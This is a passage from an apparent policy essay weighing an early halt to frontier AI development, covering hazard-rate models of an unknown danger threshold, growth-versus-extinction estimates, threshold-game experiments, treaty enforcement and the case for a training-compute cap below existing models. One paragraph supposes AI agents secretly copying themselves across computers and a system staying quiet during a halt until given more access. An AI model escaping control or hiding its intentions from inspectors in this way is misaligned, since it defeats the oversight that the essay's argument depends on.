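The planner in the second case knows less about where the threshold is than the planner in the first, but has more reason to continue, because spreading the same probability over a wider range leaves less of it on the next step. If the range were 1,000 steps, the rule would allow about 950 of them, with a 95% chance of ruin. The survivors would be more than a hundred million times richer. Not knowing where the threshold is therefore can't justify an early halt by itself. Advocates of an early halt also need a reason to expect the threshold soon.

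But even a small chance that the threshold is near can make the first step a bad bet. Suppose the planner gives a 10% chance to the five-step case and a 90% chance to the 100-step case. The hazard of the first step is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%, which is more than the 2% gain justifies. The first step is a bad bet by itself if the five-step case has more than about a 5% chance of being right. This is a better argument for stopping than an appeal to complete ignorance, because informed people disagree about how near the danger is, and it is hard to be 95% sure that the more worried ones are wrong.

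However, the rule accounts for only the next step, which can mislead a planner whose hazard will later fall. Here the hazard falls sharply after five steps, because anyone still alive by then knows that the threshold was not in the near range. If the near case has a 10% chance, a planner who continued for about 50 steps would end up with 1.21 on average, which is better than stopping at 1. By this standard, the planner should stop at once only if the near case has more than about a 26% chance. People who expect AI to become safe after a dangerous period might reason this way, and they too would be accepting a very large risk of ruin.

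Some economists also account for ambiguity aversion, a stronger dislike of poorly understood risks than of well-measured ones. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, included it in a climate model with an unknown temperature threshold for irreversible change. It slightly increased the best carbon tax, although they showed that it could lower the tax in other settings. A planner with this attitude would give extra weight to the possibility that the threshold is near, because nobody can say how likely that is.

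### How much is a richer world worth?

The bet on 50 steps looks worse once extra wealth has less value to people who are already well off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, builds this into a model of AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year. Losing a year of life is therefore about six times as bad as losing a year's consumption, and the condition for going on becomes:

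hazard rate × 6 < proportional gain

In the 100-step case, the first step has a hazard of 1%. Six times that is 6%, which is three times the 2% gain, so the planner should now stop immediately in both cases. At that gain, the threshold's possible locations would have to be spread over more than 300 steps for even the first step to be worth taking.

The multiple of six also rises as people get richer, and how fast it rises matters a great deal. Jones considers AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, a deliberately generous assumption, and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a figure that he says he made up for illustration. He compares three assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

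| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last doubling | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the AI should not run at all under any of the three assumptions. People whose estimates of the yearly risk differ by one percentage point can therefore disagree about whether to allow 40 years of rapid growth or shut AI down today.

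Under the second and third assumptions, wellbeing has a ceiling. If each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the last, and life today is worth 6 on Jones's scale, even infinite consumption would be worth only 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. The limit is lower once we account for ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would deliver part of the improvement anyway. Jones finds that immediate infinite consumption would then justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 7%, or 2.6% if each doubling is worth a quarter as much as the last.

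Longer lives change this result more than wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from about 5% to 29% under the second assumption. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the risk of death. The economic case for continuing therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. It also includes only the benefits that new general-purpose models would add to those of existing models and the specialised medical systems that MIRI's draft could still allow.

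### Waiting to learn

So far the planner learns about the threshold only by moving towards it. If research could locate it without moving closer, stopping for a while might be worthwhile even for someone who intends to continue. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

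The 100-step case shows how valuable knowing the threshold can be. A planner who knew the exact threshold would stop one step short of it and average 3.12, with no risk of ruin. A planner who proceeds without knowing it averages 1.35 at best. If each period of waiting reduces the eventual outcome by 2%, that knowledge would justify waiting up to 42 periods. Even a one-in-ten chance of obtaining it would justify waiting about six. So the distribution that seemed to favour continuing can favour a long pause, provided that people learn something during it.

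In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI while people are still learning about its possible harms. They found that adoption should be gradual and typically speed up over time. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more would be at stake. This result supports caution in deploying AI across the economy, but it does not settle whether anyone should train a more capable model, which may be dangerous before it is deployed.

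Gans, another economist, finds that when a harm is uncertain, making companies pay for it afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability makes sense for faulty products and many kinds of misuse. But it can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would leave no courts to award damages, and a company that causes a smaller disaster may still be unable to pay for all of the harm.

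Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open. Humanity could still build superintelligence after a halt, but it would have no other options left if a superintelligence escaped control. A halt would also do irreversible harm, however, because people would die waiting for medicines that AI might have helped develop.

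The planner could also use a pause to move the threshold further away. If each period of research on controlling AI reliably made one more step safe, the planner could alternate between a period of research and a step forward. Progress would take twice as long and carry no risk of ruin. Even in the five-step case, the best policy would then be to advance at the speed of safety research instead of stopping forever. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model in this direction. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results supported a pause in some cases.

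Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect when people measure the threshold in training compute. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly rate, at which two years of progress under a fixed compute cap would be equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. If the threshold were equally likely to fall within any of the next five tenfold increases, those two years would bring a 20% chance of crossing it.

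### What does delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might save most people now alive from dying of age and disease. He compares developing AI to dangerous surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of a heart condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as:

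(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would hold only for risks below 33%. Both figures come from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas MIRI wants to wait until people know how to control it.

To compare different dates, the planner has to know how fast waiting reduces the risk. In a simple version of the calculation, another year of waiting is worthwhile if research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who die that year. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder with much the same condition, except that the loss from waiting is the background risk to civilisation. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The right waiting time then depends on what the planner counts as the yearly loss:

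| Loss from waiting a year | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die, as Bostrom's 40-year average implies | 20% | About 9 years |
| 0.8% die, close to the present death rate | 7% | About 18 years |
| 0.1% chance of human extinction from other causes | 1% | About 37 years |

The first two rows differ because Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate. With 40 years left on average, that rate would be one in 40, or 2.5%, each year. But most deaths come late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population each year. His assumption therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay roughly threefold. The true rate for people alive today would rise as they aged, so the waiting time in the second row is somewhat too long.

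The last row is for someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity, including people not yet born. On this view, individual deaths are still bad, but only a risk of ending the human future can justify haste. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and a much higher risk from war or engineered diseases would shorten the wait.

In Bostrom's fuller models, which add safety research, impatience and other considerations, the best wait before launch is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. If the risk is extreme and research barely reduces it, he advises never launching. He also accepts that the best launch date could move decades later if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing, because most people could then survive the wait.

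People have different interests in the launch date. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, nevertheless finds the argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Safer methods might then tempt them to launch sooner, so spreading those methods would not always reduce the danger.

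In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and he stresses in the forum version that the best date overall would also depend on other important factors. His work shows that delay does serious harm, which advocates of an early halt have to weigh against the lives a halt might save. But modest changes in his assumptions make waits of 10 or 20 years worthwhile, so his work does not show that governments should refuse a halt of that length.

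### Is the ground already covered safe?

In the 100-step case, surviving 50 steps proves that the threshold does not lie within them. Lemoine and Traeger make the same assumption about temperature. In their model the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit of 4.27°C above the level of 1900. The hazard of further warming is:

hazard = further warming / (4.27 − current warming)

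The chance that another tenth of a degree crosses the threshold rises from 2.8% at 0.73°C of warming to 7.9% at 3°C. The possibility of a threshold lowers the best peak temperature from 3.3°C to 2.8°C in the most sensitive case examined. *Watch Your Step* (2014), a later paper by Lemoine and Traeger, also reports a reduction of up to half a degree.

That is a much milder response than an early halt. By their formula, a planner who let temperatures rise from 0.73°C to 2.8°C would have a 58% chance of crossing the threshold. The planner accepts this because crossing makes the climate worse without ending civilisation, and people can cut emissions harder afterwards. Nobody could respond after extinction, so their method can help with the AI decision even though their answer doesn't apply to it.

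The economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel worked out in the 1990s what a planner should do after going further than the rule allows, and Liski and Salanié restate their result. If crossing the threshold causes harm immediately, the planner should stay put. Going further is too dangerous, and going back would give up benefits without reducing the risk, because the absence of harm so far shows that the present position is safe. In the 100-step case, a planner who had reached step 70 should stay there rather than return to step 50. Applied to AI, this supports freezing the frontier where it is and leaving existing models in use.

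The argument fails if harm takes time to appear. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice who may already have cracked it without knowing. The ice holds for a while, and how badly the skater fares depends on how far away the shore is when the ice breaks. They call the chance that earlier steps have already set off a catastrophe the "legacy of the past".

Suppose the planner takes the first ten of the 100 steps in quick succession, and harm appears on average five years after the planner crosses the threshold. Right after the tenth step, there is a 10% chance that the planner has crossed it. Five years without harm would reduce that chance to about 4%, and ten years would reduce it to 1.5%. Had the planner taken the same ten steps at a rate of one a year, with no harm so far, the chance at the end would be about 5%. Rapid recent progress is therefore more worrying than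 the same progress made slowly, and a planner who pauses can learn something about whether the steps already taken were safe. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, similarly treat survival as good news about where the tipping point lies.

A planner may have already crossed the threshold without seeing the damage yet. Liski and Salanié find that the best response depends on whether pulling back would limit that damage. If it would not, a higher chance of having already crossed is a reason to go further and enjoy the gains while they last. If it would, a higher chance is a reason to retreat at first and return later if nothing happens. In one of their examples, a planner facing an epidemic that might overwhelm the hospitals imposes a complete lockdown, relaxes it as the danger recedes, and ends up allowing as many infections as at the start.

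If a hidden group of agents were running on one company's servers, the company could limit the harm by withdrawing its models and cutting off their access. If the agents had already copied themselves to computers around the world, withdrawing the public version would achieve much less. Even then, giving up would make sense only if people were nearly certain that nothing else they did could limit the damage.

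Quiet years are also less reassuring with AI than with melting ice. Liski and Salanié assume that a catastrophe already under way has the same chance of appearing in every year, so each quiet year makes it less likely that one is under way. But an AI system waiting for a better opportunity would stay quiet for as long as a halt denied it one. The planner might then see ten quiet years, allow the next step, and give the system the access it had been waiting for. Inspectors would have to search existing models and company networks for hidden activity, rather than rely on the passage of time.

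### Would precaution forbid everything?

An early halt resembles the precautionary principle, which the 2024 version of *Acting in the Darkness* describes as acting cautiously unless the consequences of an action are known. Guillouet and Martimort connect the principle with decision-makers who cannot observe what their predecessors did and so cannot tell how far those predecessors went. Governments are in a similar position when companies keep their training runs secret.

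Critics object that such a principle would forbid everything, because almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to disaster. They are right if ruin counts as infinitely bad, because no finite benefit could then outweigh even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. The principle would forbid a halt too, since stopping AI might leave humanity without the means to prevent a pandemic or deflect an asteroid.

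The hazard-rate rule avoids this because it treats ruin as a large but finite loss. With Jones's multiple of six, a technology that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is acceptable if it makes people at least 0.0006% better off. Ordinary inventions pass that test easily. Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls towards zero as a planner gives more weight to the distant future, unless AI also lengthens lives.

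Someone who regards extinction as incomparably worse than anything else can still choose the policy that makes it least likely overall. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, or about 10% over a century, and superintelligence would remove them, but building it carries a one-off 5% risk of extinction. Building it would then be safer than never building it. But if ten years of research could lower the one-off risk to 3%, waiting would be safer still, because the other dangers would add only about 1% over those ten years.

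A simpler form of precaution caps the total risk. Under a 1% cap, the planner may take one step if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 steps, ten if the range is 1,000 steps, and none if it is five. A wider range still permits more steps, but the planner never accepts a 50% chance of ruin. When the range is 100 steps, the planner leaves the other 99 as a safety margin because the threshold could be at any of them.

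The objection about tiny probabilities does not apply to the argument from MIRI's researchers, because they start from a 10% chance of extinction. If each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the last, Jones's figures imply that even infinite wealth would not justify a risk that large. The risk would be justified if AI also halved the death rate, but only for people who would otherwise never get those extra years of life. If a halt only postponed the lower death rate until researchers had made AI safer, the planner would have to compare a 10% risk now with the deaths during the delay and whatever risk remained at the end.

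## Does an unknown threshold make an agreement harder to keep?

A single planner who does not know where the danger threshold lies has a reason to stop well short of it. But when several states or companies decide separately, the same uncertainty can give each of them a reason to go a little further. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore justifies a safety margin but also makes it harder to get everyone to respect one.

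### A game with ten states

Suppose ten states each gain 2 from one extra unit of some activity, such as training larger models, and each lose 100 if their combined activity crosses a threshold. If they all know where the threshold is and their total is exactly at it, a state that adds a unit gains 2 but loses 100, so none does.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere over the next 100 units. Each extra unit has a 1% chance of crossing it, so a state that takes one gains 2 and bears an expected loss of only 1. Every state therefore takes one. But each unit also imposes an expected loss of 1 on each of the other nine states, which the state taking it has no selfish reason to count. If all ten take a unit, each gains 2 and bears an expected loss of 10, which leaves it 8 worse off in expectation than if none had taken one.

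When the threshold is unknown, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all held back. A known threshold turns this into a coordination game, in which each party wants to hold back as long as it expects the others to. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" then, because anyone who broke it would suffer the catastrophe too.

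If the states took their units one at a time and nothing happened, the hazard would rise as it does for a single planner. After 50 safe units, the state taking the next one would face an expected loss of 2, equal to its gain. By then the states would have run a 50% risk of catastrophe. If they had acted together, they would not have taken even the first unit, because the expected loss across all ten states is 10 and the gain is 2.

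Self-interest is enough to make a state hold back at the edge of the danger zone if the zone is no wider than the loss divided by the gain, which here is 100 / 2, or 50 units. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, self-interest would be enough for any zone up to 5,000 units wide.

### What happened in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this prediction on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

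Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per student. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel chose the number after they had contributed. A group with an unknown threshold would do best as a whole by contributing all 200 chips. But a student who held back one expensive chip saved €0.95, after giving up the €0.05 the chip would have earned them. Holding it back also raised the chance that each student would lose €15 by one percentage point, which cost that student €0.15 on average. The other nine students lost an average of €1.80 in total.

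Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, compared with none of the ten that did not know it. Groups that knew the threshold contributed 151 chips on average, and the others contributed 77. Students who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who did, but then contributed about half of what they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. The ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all avoided it.

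In both failures with a known threshold, one person contributed far less than promised. A known threshold gives everyone a reason to cooperate, but it also lets one person ruin the result for the rest.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how precisely the students knew the threshold. With the same payoffs, self-interest should be enough to avert the loss if the range of possible thresholds is no more than about 16 chips wide (the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 saving per chip).

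| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) |
| 140 to 160 | None |
| 135 to 165 | None |
| 100 to 200 | None (one group had a 7% chance) |

The success rate fell sharply when the threshold's possible range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicted. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised the share of students who contributed what they had pledged from 18% to 55%, but no group avoided the loss. Knowledge of the threshold would therefore have to be very precise to prevent a catastrophe.

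### Later experiments

The effect is weaker when people play repeatedly and can see what the others do. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), groups of six students had ten rounds to contribute. All the groups that knew the threshold reached it, while uncertainty generally lowered contributions. Contributions were lowest and most erratic when the students did not even know how likely each possible threshold was, which is the position AI developers are in. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that other researchers have found no significant difference between known and unknown probabilities.

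*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a repeat of the game with 240 people in Australia. Each had $40 and lost 90% of whatever remained if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 90% when the threshold was known to be $120, and 42% when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240.

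That gap makes the change in behaviour look larger than it was. Contributions fell only from $119 to $101, and a group that gave $120 under uncertainty would still have had only a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. In the researchers' model, the best total for a group that didn't know the threshold was about $107, so these groups came close to what was best for them jointly. However, their contributions declined over the ten rounds, while those of the groups with a known threshold held roughly steady.

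Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their average chance of avoiding the loss was 61%, although with so few groups the improvement could have been luck. Only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for $120, the middle of the range, and left no safety margin, although reaching $132 would have taken $2 more per person.

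A newer, undated experiment by Hurlstone, White and Newell, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, partly contradicts the earlier ones. It had 750 people play online in groups of five. When the threshold averaged half of what the players owned, uncertainty about it did not change contributions. When it averaged three-quarters, 64% of groups reached that level if they knew the threshold and 28% if they did not. Knowing the threshold therefore did not guarantee success when avoiding the loss required a large sacrifice, as halting AI development would.

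Results from outside the laboratory are more encouraging but less relevant. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers and found that cooperation did not break down. But the fishers knew the stock level below which fish would stop recovering well, and were unsure only whether a climate event would bring that threshold into force. Their uncertainty is more like doubt about whether AI is dangerous at all than doubt about where the danger begins.

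Nobody has run these experiments with governments or AI companies. The games also differ from AI in that players' contributions add up across the group, whereas the danger from AI depends mainly on the most capable system anyone builds. A single developer that goes too far can therefore undo everyone else's restraint, while a state that merely catches up with the leader may add little risk.

### Could the parties find the threshold instead?

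If not knowing the threshold makes an agreement harder to keep, the parties could try to find out more about it. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which people can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. They count the spread of AI among such dilemmas. Cheap information made groups more successful, but expensive information made them less successful. The information was never worth more to a buyer than the cost of contributing, so people bought it only when it was much cheaper than that.

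Groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk when buyers shared what they learned. False information did the most damage when it came from well-connected members, and large amounts of it brought cooperation close to collapse. If the model is a fair guide, governments should pay for research on the danger threshold and publish the results, because companies have too little reason to do either. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its research speed-up, which shows that the industry is far from sharing such information. But even well-funded public research might not narrow the range of possible thresholds enough, and advocates of an early halt doubt that anyone can narrow it in time.

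### Replacing an unknown line with an agreed one

Governments can keep to an agreed numerical cap without knowing where the threshold is. One may think that danger begins with the next generation of models and another that it is ten generations away, but both can tell whether a planned training run exceeds the cap. Because this argument for a cap does not depend on where the danger begins, it does not show that the cap should be low or take effect now.

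The argument supports limiting something inspectors can count. A pause triggered by test results would be harder to keep, because a developer near the trigger could dispute the measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much that such a developer could easily choose a favourable one.

However, breaking a legal limit does not itself cause a catastrophe. A company that exceeded the cap by a tenth would probably do no harm, especially if the cap included a wide safety margin. The wider the margin, the harder it may be to persuade other states to make sacrifices in response to a small breach.

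In the game with ten states, a state that adds an extra unit gains 2 and loses an expected 1, so breaking the agreement brings a net gain of 1. The cap therefore restrains only states that expect others to notice a violation and punish it. A penalty of 10 deters a violation only when the chance of being caught and punished is above 10%. If one state breaks the cap and isn't punished, the others will lower their estimates of that chance.

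Governments have already tried agreeing on a climate target without penalties. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they agreed to keep warming below 2°C but relied on voluntary cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2012 that the pledges virtually guaranteed missing the target. They also thought negotiators had wanted the number to come from science because a political choice would not have been credible. A year after Copenhagen, governments were discussing a limit of 1.5°C.

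An AI cap might hold better than the 2°C climate target, because a particular developer would be responsible for each training run that exceeded it, while no single country is responsible for passing 2°C. But the cap would also be a political choice, and governments would have to revise it as algorithms improved. Each revision would give them another chance to argue for a weaker cap.

Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a treaty with effective penalties. Its members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. A country that would lose more from these restrictions than it would gain by staying out wants to join, as long as it expects others to. An AI treaty could similarly restrict access to advanced chips, though this would give little leverage over a state that makes its own.

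### Can fear of extinction take the place of a clear line?

The problem is worse for a superintelligence ban with no numerical limit, because nobody knows where the danger begins and the parties may also disagree about what they have prohibited. A developer could take many small steps, each unlikely to be the one that a court or a rival government would call superintelligence. If one state accused another of breaking the ban, the rest would have to agree on what "superintelligence" meant before they could agree on a penalty. Even the American bill's sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. MIRI's draft avoids much of this dispute by including a presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

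Supporters of a ban can reply that a shared fear of extinction is the focal point, meaning that each party acts on it because it expects the others to do the same. Lord Hunt comes close to this argument when he appeals to the ban on chemical weapons in his case for a moratorium.

The theory supports this reply if the feared loss is large enough. If the loss in the ten-state game rises from 100 to 10,000, each extra unit adds an expected loss of 100, even when the threshold could be anywhere in a 100-unit range. No state would accept that for a gain of 2. Dannenberg and colleagues cite a similar result by McBride, who found that greater uncertainty can increase contributions when what people stand to lose is valuable enough. Extinction is a far greater loss than €15 or a damaged climate, so the collapse of cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments may be a poor guide to how frightened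 governments would act.

But every party that could build the system has to share the fear. A government that sees only a 1% chance that such a threshold exists would put the expected loss from the extra unit at 1 instead of 100, and would take the unit. Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI suggests that at least one of the governments that matter most is not yet frightened enough.

Even governments that were equally afraid would need to know which projects to stop. The British and American bills try to specify these projects through rules on precursors, and the American bill would also temporarily limit training compute. Relying more on such rules makes a ban easier to enforce, but it also makes the ban more like the cap that its supporters hoped to do without.

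## Why do some proposals set the cap below models that already exist?

In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, although by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that. This choice looks odd because it seems to forbid runs much smaller than those that produced the best models of 2025, which MIRI did not think were dangerous in the relevant sense.

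### Where the lines fall

MIRI compares its cap with two models whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The largest training runs are far bigger and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

| Training compute | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring above this level |
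| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's limit on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's limit on new training runs |
| About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 |
| About 5 × 10^24 FLOP | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI's 2024 limit; the European Union's threshold for systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's threshold for a "frontier model" |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | The largest runs so far |

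A training run at MIRI's limit would cost about a million dollars. The limit for modifying older models is ten times lower because many of them are already public. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody could stop people from using those models, but inspectors could stop anyone from modifying them heavily.

Arms treaties have also set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than 4,000 warheads. MIRI's draft is less strict in that it leaves existing models in use, but this would let some owners keep models trained with a hundred times more compute than anyone else could lawfully use.

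### Why a smaller run can produce a better model

A limit on FLOP does not hold capability at a fixed level. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The later model used roughly a tenth as much training compute and did better on tests. It took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, so MIRI's cap would have allowed it but forbidden its weaker predecessor.

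When MIRI explained its cap in November 2025, it imagined an agreement taking effect one to two years later. Methods would improve in the meantime, so a cap at the size of the largest existing runs would by then permit much more capable models. MIRI also does not know how far above existing models the danger begins, so it wants a further margin.

How low the cap should be also depends on its purpose. Someone worried about unemployment might want it low enough to stop anyone from ever training a better model than those already in use. MIRI's main aim is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it acknowledges that a cap set too low would waste a great deal of value.

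### What 10^24 FLOP will be worth

If training methods become r times more compute-efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now will achieve the same result as a run of r² × 10^24 FLOP with today's methods. The last column below gives the time until a run at the cap matches a run of 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly improvement | Worth after one year | Worth after two years | Time to match 10^26 |
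|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

After two years, a run at MIRI's cap would still fall short of 10^26 at the two slowest rates, just reach it at tenfold a year, and exceed it at the two fastest rates. A cap that looks extreme today could therefore be too loose by the time it took effect. If methods improved tenfold in the year since MIRI explained its choice, the cap would now have to be 10^23 to be as strict as it was then.

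PauseAI's limit of 10^25 leaves less room. At a threefold annual rate, it would be equivalent to 9 × 10^25 after two years, and at a sixfold rate, 3.6 × 10^26. However, PauseAI's 2024 proposal also covers any model expected to surpass GPT-4.

### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only improvements in pre-training, so it excludes the gains from teaching models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% confidence interval for this rate of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, recalculated with newer data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates close to threefold, including a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

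Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They then assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k sets how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing large and small models within three families of Meta's Llama, because the models in each family share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), which is about 6.

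The estimated rate of improvement in methods depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability rises with extra compute. If k is small, better methods must account for more of the progress. One Llama family alone gives a rate of fourfold a year, and another gives twentyfold. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

The highest rates come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each one, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60-fold.

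Individual scores gave results ranging from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. One reader objected that such a wide range shows the method is unreliable, and that newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks or may have seen the questions in training. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, lower than his headline figure, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Scher and his critic were closer than this suggests. Both forecast the least compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release in September 2025. That model was trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and his critic's was 3 × 10^23. So even the critic expected that, within a year, someone could match a model above MIRI's cap with a training run well below it.

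Epoch AI's article estimates a rate of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's paper *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) quotes a range from threefold to sixtyfold. Over two years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400, so nobody can choose a cap with much precision.

### Catching up and going further

Scher's rates measure how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with those trained with more. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation does not let a developer surpass the best model available to learn from.

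The 3.6 × 10^27 in the table is doubtful because it applies a catch-up rate at a level where there may be no larger model to catch up with. Scher's estimate is better evidence that someone could soon reproduce today's best models under the cap than that someone could build much better ones.

That is only partly reassuring, because developers will keep training larger models until an agreement takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. After two more years at that rate, the largest training runs would use 25 times as much compute as today's, and developers could then distil smaller models from the resulting ones. MIRI's judgement that the models of 2025 were not dangerous would not cover those new models.

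Progress might also slow once training runs stop growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes, both of which help more at larger scale, could account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

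If most progress works this way, a cap would hold back much of the improvement assumed in the table. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from them to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

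### Why the cap comes with limits on research

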